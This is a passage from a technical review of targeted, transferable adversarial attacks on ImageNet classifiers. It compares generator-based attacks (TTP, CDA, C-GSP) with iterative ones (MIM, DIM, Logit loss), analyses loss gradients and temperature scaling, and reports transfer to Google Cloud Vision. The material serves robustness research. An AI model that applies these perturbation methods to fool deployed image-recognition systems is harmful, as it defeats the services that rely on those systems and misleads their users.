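The appendix to the TTP paper, however, has FDA rates that neither FDA paper contains, including some at ε = 32 and some for WideResNet and adversarially trained victims, so somebody must have run the attack. The appendix's rates at ε = 16 for DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 match those in the main table, so the team may have mixed published figures with its own.

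The TTP paper's FDA(N) rates can't come from that attack's main published results, which include no VGG surrogate. Where the two sets of results overlap, the TTP paper's rates are lower. For five layers with cross-entropy, Inkawhich and colleagues reported 57.9% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and 50.1% in the opposite direction, while the TTP paper has 48.3% for both. Some difference is natural because Inkawhich and colleagues used random target classes.

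With the published rates, CDA would still lead by about 18 points on transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. On transfer from DenseNet-121, FDA(N) and CDA would be practically equal.

Both FDA papers also use only images that the surrogate and the victim classify correctly before the attack, while Naseer and colleagues alter every image outside the target class. ResNet-50 mislabels about 24% of the clean validation images and DenseNet-121 about 25%, so the FDA papers leave out at least a quarter of the images for this pair. The remaining images are probably harder to push into another class. If so, any copied FDA rates are slightly low by comparison.

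### A larger budget helps the iterative attacks little

The appendix repeats the smaller test from ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121 as the victim, ε doubled to 32, and two other iterative methods added. The skip gradient method (SGM) gives more weight to gradients that flow back through skip connections. Linear backpropagation (LinBP) ignores some of the network's nonlinear steps when it computes the gradient.

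| Attack | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| MIM | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| DIM | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Po-TRIP | 18.2% | 30.0% |
| FDA, one layer | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| SGM | 25.9% | 40.6% |
| SGM with LinBP | 34.5% | 40.0% |
| FDA(N) | 48.3% | 52.3% |
| TTP | 84.4% | 87.0% |

Even with twice the perturbation budget, every iterative attack scores more than 20 points below CDA at ε = 16. So the size of the budget isn't what limits them on this victim model, much as Liu and colleagues found in 2016.

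### Victims trained in other ways

Naseer and colleagues also attacked versions of ResNet-50 that differ from the surrogate only in how they were trained. One was trained with AugMix, which blends several random distortions of each training photograph. Others were trained on stylized ImageNet, with or without the ordinary photographs. The remaining four were adversarially trained against very small changes to the images. For two of them, the changes were limited to half a unit or one unit per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale (the $L_\infty$ limit). For the other two, the total size of the change was limited (the $L_2$ norm). The test used ten targets and all 49,950 images for each.

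| Victim's training | Accuracy on clean images | GAP | CDA | TTP | CDA, ε = 32 | TTP, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.5% | 51.6% | 59.8% | 73.1% | 63.2% | 78.7% |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 74.6% | 76.9% | 75.9% | 87.4% | 76.8% | 91.3% |
| Stylized images only | 60.2% | 13.0% | 9.2% | 30.2% | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Adversarial, $L_\infty$ of 0.5 | 73.7% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 27.6% | 46.8% |
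| Adversarial, $L_\infty$ of 1 | 72.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 6.7% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial, $L_2$ of 0.1 | 74.8% | 23.4% | 23.9% | 45.4% | 57.5% | 76.0% |
| Adversarial, $L_2$ of 0.5 | 73.2% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 16.1% | 30.9% |

Adversarial training against changes of half a unit reduces the success rates of GAP and CDA to about 2%, although the attacks may change each value by 32 times as much. It lowers accuracy on clean images by only 2.4 points from an ordinary ResNet-50's 76.2%. Training on stylized images alone lowers accuracy by 16 points and protects less. In the appendix's smaller test, no iterative attack exceeded 0.6% success at ε = 16 against the network trained against half-unit changes.

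A larger budget helps a great deal against these networks. Doubling ε from 16 to 32 multiplies CDA's rate on the half-unit network by 13 and TTP's by 10. Training TTP against four ResNets instead of one also raises its rate on that network, from 4.6% to 14.2% at ε = 16 and from 46.8% to 70.2% at ε = 32. Naseer and colleagues didn't train GAP or CDA on several surrogates, so this test doesn't show whether they would gain as much.

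Another group of defences cleans the image before an ordinary network classifies it. TTP beat GAP and CDA against all four that Naseer and colleagues tried. JPEG compression was the least effective defence. NRP, a purifying network that the same five researchers had built, was the most effective at ε = 16 but failed quickly as ε grew. At ε = 32, median blur worked better, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by 13 to 20 points, compared with less than 3 for NRP.

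### Does transfer depend on how similar the networks are?

Naseer and colleagues found that targeted transfer within one family of networks weakens as the difference in size grows, whether the source network is the smaller or the larger one. Perturbations made on ResNet-18 transfer poorly to ResNet-152, as expected for a stronger victim. But perturbations made on ResNet-152 also work better on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18, even though ResNet-18 is the weakest of the three. In the notes to their code, they write that all targeted attacks, iterative or generative, show this pattern, unlike untargeted attacks. They attribute it to differences in architecture, such as depth and the presence of skip connections.

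The main results partly fit this. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 have skip connections, unlike VGG-19, and all eight attacks transferred better between those two, in either direction, than from either of them to VGG-19.

Other pairs fit the explanation less well. With ResNet-50 as the source, TTP, CDA, GAP, Po-TRIP and DIM all did better on DenseNet-121 than on ResNet-152 or WideResNet, which belong to ResNet-50's own family. With DenseNet-121 as the source, TTP did slightly better on VGG-19 (58.9%) than on ResNet-152 (57.1%), even though ResNet-152 has skip connections and VGG-19 doesn't. It's hard to say whether such cases count against the explanation without a numerical measure of how much two networks differ.

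Similarity also can't explain why direction matters so much, because two networks are equally different whichever one the attacker holds. TTP succeeded on 78.2% of images from ResNet-50 to VGG-19 but on 45.9% the other way. CDA succeeded on 64.6% and 16.2%. Some surrogates are better than others. All eight attacks had their highest average from ResNet-50 and their lowest from VGG-19, and FDA also did worst from VGG-19.

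An attacker who has only VGG networks can partly compensate by training against several of them. When Naseer and colleagues trained TTP against four VGGs of different depths, its success rate rose from 45.9% to 71.7% on ResNet-50 and from 32.6% to 48.0% on WideResNet. With four DenseNets, transfer success reached 77% to 89%.

Training differences can matter more than architecture. The victim trained with AugMix has the same architecture as the surrogate, but GAP and CDA hit the target on it less often than on DenseNet-121, by 20 and 14 points respectively. TTP transferred better to VGG networks with batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs, than to those without it, so a victim listed only as "VGG-16" may be the easier or the harder version.

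The main test has no victim from the Inception family. *Everywhere Attack* later tested the ten published TTP generators for ResNet-50 on the 1,000 contest images. They hit the target 79.5% of the time on DenseNet-121, close to the 2021 result, but only 39.8% on Inception-v3. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports almost the same rates, 79.6% and 40.3%. TTP's scores of around 80% from ResNet-50 reproduce well, but they depend on which victims are tested.

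### What the default settings leave open

The comparison among GAP, CDA and TTP is on fairly even terms, because all three use the same generator architecture and a frozen surrogate. Their order also holds in the 100-target test. The gap between generators and iterative attacks is harder to interpret, because the default settings for MIM and DIM came from untargeted work. MIM usually runs for 10 steps and DIM for about 19, and both minimize cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks as the surrogate becomes confident.

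MIM and DIM already hit the target on the surrogate about 99% of the time, so Naseer and colleagues could not have seen from those results that the runs were too short. Success on a victim can keep rising long after that. *SoK* (2023), a study of how researchers evaluate attacks on networks they can't inspect, found no standard number of steps for targeted tests. It used 40, compared with the usual 10 for untargeted tests, and most of its attacks still improved when run for 100. It recommends continuing until the success rate levels off, which is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' argument for longer targeted runs.

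In the notes to their code, Naseer and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that optimizing a single image "inherently lacks the ability to model global perturbations". The 2021 test doesn't show whether single-image attacks did poorly because of an inherent limit or because they ran for too few steps with an unsuitable loss. As a baseline for its own method, *Everywhere Attack* ran an attack with the same components as DIM-TI for 200 steps, still with cross-entropy and an ε of 16. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it hit random targets on 44.9% of images. That is 21 times DIM-TI's rate in the 2021 test and almost three times DIM's, but still well below GAP's. The images and targets differed between the two tests, and perhaps the smoothing kernel did too, so the extra steps may not explain the whole increase.

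## The same attacks with 300 steps and a different loss

To see what iterative attacks can do when they run long enough, Zhao and colleagues gave them up to 300 steps and also replaced cross-entropy with a simpler loss. Their Logit attack minimizes

$$L_{Logit} = -z_t(x'),$$

which means that it raises the target class's raw score and ignores every other class.

They used the 1,000 contest images with their assigned targets, an ε of 16 and a step size of 2. With every loss, the attack combined momentum, random resizing and padding (DI), and translation-invariant smoothing (TI) with a small kernel. A pixel can reach the limit of 16 in eight steps, so most of a 300-step run adjusts the perturbation within that limit. The table gives targeted success rates after 20, 100 and 300 steps. Po+Trip is the loss used by the attack listed as Po-TRIP in the 2021 results.

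| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6% | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7% | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4% | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4% | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1% | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9% | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4% | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7% | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7% |
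| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1% | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7% | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2% |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9% | 0.8 / 3.1 / 3.3% | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3% |

More steps and the new loss work much better together than separately. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, changing the loss at 20 steps adds 2.4 points, and running cross-entropy for 300 steps adds 15.7, but doing both adds 45.6. With VGG-16 as the source model, the extra steps don't improve cross-entropy.

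These numbers reproduce well. For ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 at 300 steps, *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports 44.3% with cross-entropy and 71.8% with Logit, averaged over three runs. *Logit Margin Matters* reports 42.7% and 71.8%, averaged over five.

Even the 20-step cross-entropy attack scored 26.9% on this pair, whereas DIM-TI, which had the same three components, scored 2.1% in the 2021 test. The images and targets differed, but such a large gap supports the suspicion that the smoothing kernel lowered the 2021 baseline's score, probably more than the number of steps did.

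### Short runs can reverse a ranking

Zhao and colleagues warn that comparing attacks before they converge can give misleading results. They also see no reason to limit a real attacker to 20 steps, since the whole computation runs on the attacker's own machine.

Results for an attack by Wei and colleagues show that a 20-step test can favor the worse method. At every step, the attack perturbs an enlarged random crop covering a tenth of the picture as well as the whole picture, and it optimizes the perturbation to produce similar internal features on both. With cross-entropy, from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it hit the target on 6.2% of images after 20 steps, compared with 27.1% for the version without crops. After 300 steps, it hit the target on 54.2%, compared with 44.3% for the version without crops.

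### Why random resizing matters most

Zhao and colleagues found that DI alone produced most of the gain, although all three components together worked best. They argue that momentum can stabilize the direction of an attack but can't make it point more accurately toward the target class.

To see how the perturbation changes, Wei and colleagues used DenseNet-121 and cross-entropy to make two perturbations per picture, one with plain I-FGSM and one with all three components. They then added each perturbation to the other pictures in the set and counted how often DenseNet-121 output the target class. The perturbations from the combined attack always worked on more pictures. Wei and colleagues credit DI, because a perturbation that has to work at many sizes and positions depends less on the particular picture underneath.

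Their comparison changes all three components at once, so it can't isolate the effect of DI. But *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* found that simple image scaling is highly effective for targeted transfer, which also suggests that DI matters.

### Po+Trip and its vanishing lead

The main term of Po+Trip, the loss from *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, is a distance whose gradient grows as the picture approaches the target class, whereas cross-entropy's shrinks. The attack divides the surrogate's logits by the sum of their absolute values, which gives a vector $u$, and measures the distance from $u$ to the target label $v$ as

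$$d(u,v) = \mathrm{arccosh}\!\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right).$$

This is the distance in the Poincaré ball, a curved geometry in which the edge of the ball is infinitely far from every point inside. A label with a 1 for the target class would lie on the edge, so the attack uses 0.9999 instead. With only two classes, moving $u$ from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) lowers the distance from 9.9 to 7.7. Moving it on to (0.99, 0.01) lowers the distance to 5.3, so raising the first entry by 0.09 reduces the distance slightly more than raising it by 0.4 did.

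With 1,000 classes the effect is much weaker. Suppose the target's logit rises from 0 to 30 while the other 999 logits have an average size of 2. The target's share of the total is then only 1.5%, and the distance has fallen from 9.91 to 9.88. This fits measurements by Zhao and colleagues, in which the Po+Trip loss stayed almost constant throughout the attack.

The "Trip" part is a triplet loss, which pulls the logits towards the target label and pushes them away from the true one:

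$$L_{Trip} = \max\{0,\; D(l,t) - D(l,y) + \gamma\}.$$

Here $D$ is 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the logits $l$ and a label, and the margin γ is 0.007. This term has a weight of 0.01.

In the original test, *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* used six networks, three from the Inception family and three ResNets. It attacked five at a time for 20 steps and tested on the sixth. Po+Trip averaged 38.0%, compared with 29.1% for DIM with cross-entropy. The Poincaré distance alone reached 35.9%, so it accounted for most of the gain.

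Zhao and colleagues call this an easy test because every victim model is closely related to some of the surrogates. They repeated the test with all three components and more steps.

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6% | 87.7% |
| Po+Trip | 56.8% | 84.4% |
| Logit | 57.8% | 88.1% |

Po+Trip beat cross-entropy on all six victims at 20 steps but lost on all six at 100 steps. Stopping early doesn't explain all of Po+Trip's successes, though, because it still beat cross-entropy at 300 steps when ResNet-50 was the only surrogate. It didn't when DenseNet-121 was the only surrogate.

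The easy test also hides the advantage of the Logit attack, which beat cross-entropy by only 0.4 points at 100 steps. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a harder test with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. Three of the networks serve as surrogates, and the fourth is the victim, whose architecture is not closely related to theirs. They published the results only as a chart, but Wei and colleagues report numbers from their own 300-step runs.

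| Held-out victim | Cross-entropy | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.1% | 70.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.2% | 82.3% |
| VGG-16 | 51.6% | 82.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 16.1% | 29.1% |

Logit now leads by 27 points on average. Inception-v3 remains the hardest model to attack, which Zhao and colleagues tentatively attribute to its heavily engineered design.

In their version of this test, Po+Trip did worse than cross-entropy on some victims. They suggest that its growing gradients made the steps too large, so the attack overshot the best solution. But all these attacks take sign steps, which change a pixel value by 2 whatever the gradient's size.

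### Does cross-entropy fail because its gradient vanishes?

The same objection applies to the explanation that Zhao and colleagues give for the success of the Logit attack. Written in terms of the logits, cross-entropy is

$$J = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_t} = -1 + \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = -1 + p_t,$$

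where $p_t$ is the probability of the target class. For the Logit loss the derivative is always −1. Once the surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.999, cross-entropy's gradient is a thousandth of the Logit attack's. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the cross-entropy attack stalls at this point while the Logit attack keeps improving.

Multiplying a gradient by 0.001 doesn't change its sign, so the step is the same. MIM's normalization also removes the overall scale from the running sum. With a single surrogate, the two losses can therefore produce different images only if their gradients point in different directions.

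They do. Cross-entropy's derivative with respect to any other class's logit $z_i$ is $p_i$, so the full gradient with respect to the picture is

$$\nabla_x J = -(1-p_t)\left[\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{i\neq t} \frac{p_i}{1-p_t}\,\nabla_x z_i\right].$$

The factor $1-p_t$ vanishes, but it only affects the gradient's scale. The bracket contains the direction the Logit attack follows, minus a weighted average of the directions that raise the rival classes. The weights add up to 1 however small the rivals' probabilities become, so cross-entropy keeps pushing the rivals down.

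Suppose that raising pixel A by one unit raises the target's logit by 2 and the strongest rival's by 3, while raising pixel B by one unit raises the target's by 1 and doesn't change the rival's. If this rival has nearly all the remaining probability, the bracket is about (−1, 1). Cross-entropy lowers pixel A even though each unit of change lowers the target's logit by 2, because it lowers the rival's by 3. The Logit attack raises both pixels. Lowering pixel A helps on the surrogate, but a victim may have a different strongest rival, and a higher target logit would probably be more useful there.

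An experiment in the appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper supports this. They tried the C&W loss, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which lowers the difference between the highest logit among the other classes and the target's logit. Without a cap on that difference, the loss's gradient with respect to these two logits never shrinks. Yet the Logit attack beat it by a large margin with every cap they tried and with none, so the direction of the gradient matters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suppressing other classes may interfere with raising the target's logit.

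The gradient's size could still matter in some implementations. The published algorithm for Po+Trip adds gradients to the running sum without dividing them by their norm. With cross-entropy, the large early gradients would then outweigh the tiny later ones, which could produce the "noise curing" that *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* describes. Size can also matter when the attacker averages the losses of several surrogates, because a surrogate that already predicts the target confidently contributes almost nothing to the combined gradient.

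### The logit margin and the temperature

*Logit Margin Matters* gives a different explanation. It tracked the logits of 50 pictures during attacks on ResNet-50 and measured the margin, which is the average lead of the target's logit over the 20 highest others. Under cross-entropy, the margin rose quickly and then levelled off, after which the target's logit and the competing logits fell together. Under the Logit loss, both the target's logit and the margin kept growing. A larger margin should help the picture stay in the target class on a victim model with different decision boundaries.

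To keep the margin growing, the paper divides all logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. If the target's logit is 10 higher than its only rival's, the rival's probability is normally 0.00005. With $T$ at 5, the difference shrinks to 2 and the rival's probability rises to 0.12, so the loss can still fall substantially. The rates below are for 300 steps.

| Loss | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 |
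|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7% | 18.4% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7% | 36.1% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 47.5% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0% | 49.3% | 11.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| Logit | 71.8% | 43.5% | 13.9% |

A single constant thus raises cross-entropy from 42.7% to 77.8%, six points above the Logit attack.

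Temperature also changes the direction of the gradient, because each rival's weight is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. If one rival's logit is 5 above another's, it gets 148 times the weight when $T$ is 1 but 2.7 times when $T$ is 5. Raising the temperature therefore spreads the attack's push over many classes instead of directing it mainly against the strongest rival. *Logit Margin Matters* shows that at a very high temperature the push against all 1,000 classes nearly cancels out, which leaves the Logit attack's direction. In its tests, $T$ = 100 gave 72.3% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, almost the same as Logit.

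Pushing down rival classes can help, depending on the source model. With ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 as the source model, spreading the push over many rivals worked better than not pushing at all. With VGG-16, it worked worse unless the temperature was high enough to make the push negligible.

The plateau in the margin is harder to explain by direction alone. Lowering cross-entropy is equivalent to raising

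$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = z_t - \log\sum_{i\neq t} e^{z_i},$$

which is itself a kind of margin over the rivals. An attack that took full-sized steps in this direction ought to keep increasing it, at least until it ran out of budget. That the margin levelled off, while the Logit attack achieved a larger one without aiming for it, suggests that small gradients did weaken the cross-entropy runs, perhaps through the running sum. The vanishing-gradient explanation may therefore be partly right, though a sign step by itself gives it no way to work.

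The best temperature differs between surrogates, so *Logit Margin Matters* also tried dividing the logits by the current gap between the two highest. This needs no tuning and reached 76.5% from ResNet-50 and 14.5% from VGG-16, both against DenseNet-121. Another loss maximizes the cosine between the surrogate's final features and the target class's weights. It reached 77.2% from ResNet-50 but only 0.5% from VGG-16. Combining the cosine loss with $T$ = 5 gave the best results from the two stronger surrogates, including 61.9% from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, compared with 43.5% for Logit.

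Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, trace the differences between surrogates to the spread of their logits. If one network's logits vary twice as much as another's, the same temperature leaves its softmax much more sharply peaked. They divide each picture's logits by

$$C = \frac{z_{\max} - \mu}{\sigma T},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that picture's logits. Dividing by $\sigma T$ alone beat the Logit loss but not the earlier temperature and gap methods. According to Weng and colleagues, σ grows along with the target's logit during the attack and flattens the probabilities too much. The full formula did better than both earlier methods.

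### Logit against TTP

In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues claim better results than the "resource-intensive" state of the art, by which they mean FDA and TTP. They tested directly against TTP, using TTP's ten target classes and the 1,000 contest images. The surrogate was either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets of different depths, and the VGG-16 victim had batch normalization.

| ε | Attack | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | Four ResNets → DenseNet-121 | Four ResNets → VGG-16 |
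|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 16 | Logit | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 8 | TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8 | Logit | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

TTP is still ahead by 3.7 and 6.1 points with one surrogate and the usual ε of 16. The abstract's claim holds for the ensembles and, on DenseNet-121, for the smaller budget. The body of the paper more modestly describes the results at ε = 16 as "comparable".

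Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP performs worse at ε = 8 because it relies on recognizable patterns of the target class, which require larger perturbations. They don't state whether they trained new generators for the smaller budget. If they only clipped the output of generators trained at ε = 16, the comparison was unfair to TTP.

The test also covers only ResNet surrogates. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, TTP reached 68.7% in the 2021 test, while the Logit attack reached 43.7% here. From a VGG network to ResNet-50, the rates were 45.9% and 11.2%. The images, targets and VGG versions differed between the tests, but these gaps are much wider than those with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. With one good surrogate, ResNet-50, the Logit attack therefore nearly closed the gap between DIM and the generators, but it probably didn't with others.

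Changing the loss can also improve generators. *Logit Margin Matters* trained TTP's generator against ResNet-50 with cross-entropy instead of TTP's loss and kept the other settings the same.

| Generator's loss | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 78.2% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 70.4% | 79.0% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 86.7% | 90.6% | 90.3% | 93.2% |

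Plain cross-entropy averages 76.0% on these four victims, less than 4 points below TTP. Much of TTP's lead over GAP and CDA may come from its training setup rather than from matching distributions. With the temperature at 5, the generator beats TTP by more than 10 points on average and needs no photographs of the target class.

The size of the gradient can matter here. A higher temperature, like the logarithm in GAP's loss, lets the generator keep learning from pictures that are already classified as the target.

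### Logit against FDA, with no limit on the change

Zhao and colleagues made 4,000 pictures with random targets for each attack to compare their attacks with FDA's published results for unlimited ε. They left out momentum because it made the results worse in this setting.

| Attack | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, four layers + cross-entropy | 65.8% | 48.1% |
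| Cross-entropy | 69.3% | 54.1% |
| Po+Trip | 88.1% | 67.8% |
| Logit | 84.1% | 74.2% |

Cross-entropy leads FDA by only 3.5 and 6 points, and Po+Trip beat Logit on DenseNet-121.

The resulting images partly resemble their target classes. Zhao and colleagues infer that targeted transfer depends on features that different networks learn and people also recognize, whereas an untargeted attack can exploit patterns people don't recognize. At ε = 16, the same features are too faint to change what a person sees.

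This led them to try making one perturbation for all pictures without any training images. They ran the Logit attack for 300 steps on a plain grey image, then added the perturbation to all 1,000 contest images. Averaged over all 1,000 target classes, with ε at 16, it made VGG-16 output the target for 65.9% of images, ResNet-50 for 22.8% and Inception-v3 for 4.7%. With cross-entropy loss, the rates were 20.1%, 9.2% and 2.6%. GAP's universal perturbations had reached 52.0% on Inception-v3 with ε at only 10, so training on real pictures still helps a lot on that network.

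### Likely and unlikely targets

An attack's chance of success also depends on how plausible the target is. In a 2022 talk, Zhao and colleagues gave the example of a tabby cat, for which a classifier might rank "tiger cat" second and "airplane" last. They chose targets by how the classifier ranked them for the unaltered picture, and *Logit Margin Matters* repeated the test with attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

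| Target's rank | Cross-entropy, Zhao | Cross-entropy, rerun | Logit, Zhao | Logit, rerun | Cross-entropy with T = 5, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 77.4% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 91.3% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 58.6% | 81.3% | 83.2% | 88.7% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 26.9% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 77.1% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 23.7% | 71.0% | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 16.7% | 65.1% | 64.9% | 70.1% |
| 1000th | 25.1% | 7.0% | 52.8% | 52.4% | 58.8% |

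In the original test, cross-entropy beat Logit when the target was the second most likely class but did much worse when the target was unlikely. Zhao and colleagues warn that testing only easy targets would have made cross-entropy look like the best loss.

The Logit results agree within 2 points, but the rerun's cross-entropy rates are 12 to 23 points lower, and cross-entropy loses to Logit in the rerun even when the target is the second-ranked class. The rerun's cross-entropy rates look too low. *Logit Margin Matters* also reports 42.7% for cross-entropy on the contest's assigned targets, whose average rank is about 500 if they are roughly random. That is close to the 43.1% that Zhao and colleagues report for rank 500 and far from the rerun's 23.7%. In both versions, Logit's advantage grows as the target becomes less likely.

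### Google Cloud Vision

Zhao and colleagues also tested the attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. They altered 100 pictures that the service had labelled correctly. They used all four of their networks together to make the changes, ran 300 steps, and did not query the service to guide the attack.

| Loss | Target label returned | True label missing |
|---|---|---|
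| Cross-entropy | 7% | 51% |
| Po+Trip | 8% | 44% |
| Logit | 18% | 51% |

The service returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%, and an attack counted as a targeted success if the target appeared anywhere among them. The researchers also accepted labels close in meaning to the target, because the service doesn't use ImageNet's class list. This standard is looser than the one in the other tests, where the target has to come first.

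With 100 pictures, chance can move a rate of 18% by about 4 points either way, so cross-entropy and Po+Trip are indistinguishable here, while Logit's lead is probably real. *Logit Margin Matters* repeated the test and got 16% for Logit and 15% for cross-entropy with $T$ = 5. Cross-entropy with the temperature had beaten Logit by 6 points from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, but it had no such lead on the commercial service.

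## Results on newer networks and shared test code

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the Logit attack performed nearly as well as TTP. Yang and colleagues ran it from two other surrogates, Inception-v3 and a revised version of ResNet-152, and compared it with MIM, DIM, CDA and a generator of their own. In those tests, the Logit attack performed far worse than the generators.

### C-GSP: one generator for several targets

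Yang and colleagues' generator, C-GSP, takes the target label as a second input, as GAP++ does, so one generator can serve several target classes. Each training round samples a batch of images and, independently, a random target for each one. Training then updates the generator's weights to lower the surrogate's cross-entropy for those targets.

If $f$ is the generator's raw output, the perturbation is

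$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \tanh(f).$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, δ can't exceed ε. Its slope is $1-\tanh^2(f)$, which gets small for large outputs but never reaches zero. With ε at 16, a raw output of 1.5 changes the pixel by 14.5 and still lets through 18% of the gradient. CDA would clip a raw change of 24, also 1.5 times the budget, to 16 and let through no gradient.

Yang and colleagues cover all 1,000 classes with 20 generators, each trained on a group of 50 dissimilar classes. The method represents each class by its weights in the surrogate's last layer and computes a similarity $L_{ij}$ for every pair, equal to 1 for identical classes. It then draws each group with a probability proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. For a group of two, the determinant is $1-L_{12}^2$, which is 0.19 when the similarity is 0.9 and 0.99 when it is 0.1. The method is therefore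 about five times as likely to draw the dissimilar pair.

The main test used the 1,000 contest images, each with eight target classes, and an ε of 16. The table below averages the published rates over six normally trained victim models and over three with ensemble adversarial training. The times are per image with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Steps | Time | Inception-v3 → normal | Inception-v3 → adversarially trained | ResNet-152 → normal | ResNet-152 → adversarially trained |
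|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 10 | 130 ms | 0.5% | 0.1% or less | 0.4% | 0.1% or less |
| DIM | 20 | 260 ms | 2.4% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Logit | 300 | 3,900 ms | 3.2% | 0.2% | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| CDA | one pass | 15 ms | 45.1% | 1.6% | 40.7% | 14.3% |
| C-GSP | one pass | 15 ms | 51.1% | 36.4% | 47.0% | 31.2% |

MIM and DIM had the short default runs that made the 2021 TTP comparison hard to interpret, but the Logit attack ran for its full 300 steps and hit the target on 99.6% of images on Inception-v3 itself. So short runs can't explain why it transfers at 3% while CDA transfers at 45%. The choice of surrogate can explain much of this gap. Zhao and colleagues also found that their Logit attack barely transfers from Inception-v3, with 5.3% on DenseNet-121. An attacker who has only Inception-v3 does much better with a generator than with an iterative attack, whatever loss the iterative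 attack uses.

The low rates from ResNet-152 are more surprising, since ResNet-50 had been a good surrogate for the Logit attack. The attack's success rate was 12.4% from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-201, compared with 72.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 in Zhao and colleagues' test. Both surrogates have skip connections, but they differ in depth, design version and training, and none of these tests separates their effects.

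With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, smoothing the finished perturbation raised CDA's average on the adversarially trained victims from 1.6% to 5.1%, as earlier tests would suggest. But with ResNet-152, smoothing lowered the average from 14.3% to 5.8%. The usual advice to smooth against adversarially trained victims therefore fails for CDA when ResNet-152 is the surrogate.

In a second test, each of the 1,000 images had its own random target from all 1,000 classes, and the surrogate was Inception-v3. MIM hit the target on at most 0.3% of images on any victim. DIM averaged 1.3%, Logit 2.0% and the 20 C-GSP generators 29.1%. Also averaging the gradients of several darkened copies of each image raised DIM's rate to 2.5%, above Logit's. The test excluded CDA because it would have needed 1,000 generators.

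### A fixed perturbation and a test on faces

Yang and colleagues also trained a version of C-GSP for one target, "sea lion", and compared it with UAE, an earlier attack that adds the same perturbation to every image. Both attacks used MS-COCO photographs for training and ε = 10. From ResNet-152 to VGG-16, UAE hit the target on 1.6% of images and C-GSP on 29.8%. From VGG-16 to ResNet-152, the rates were only 0.01% and 0.14%, although each attack still changed the victim's prediction on more than a third of the images. Transfer from VGG-16 worked better against the similar VGG-19, where UAE hit the target on 13.7% of images and C-GSP on 38.6%.

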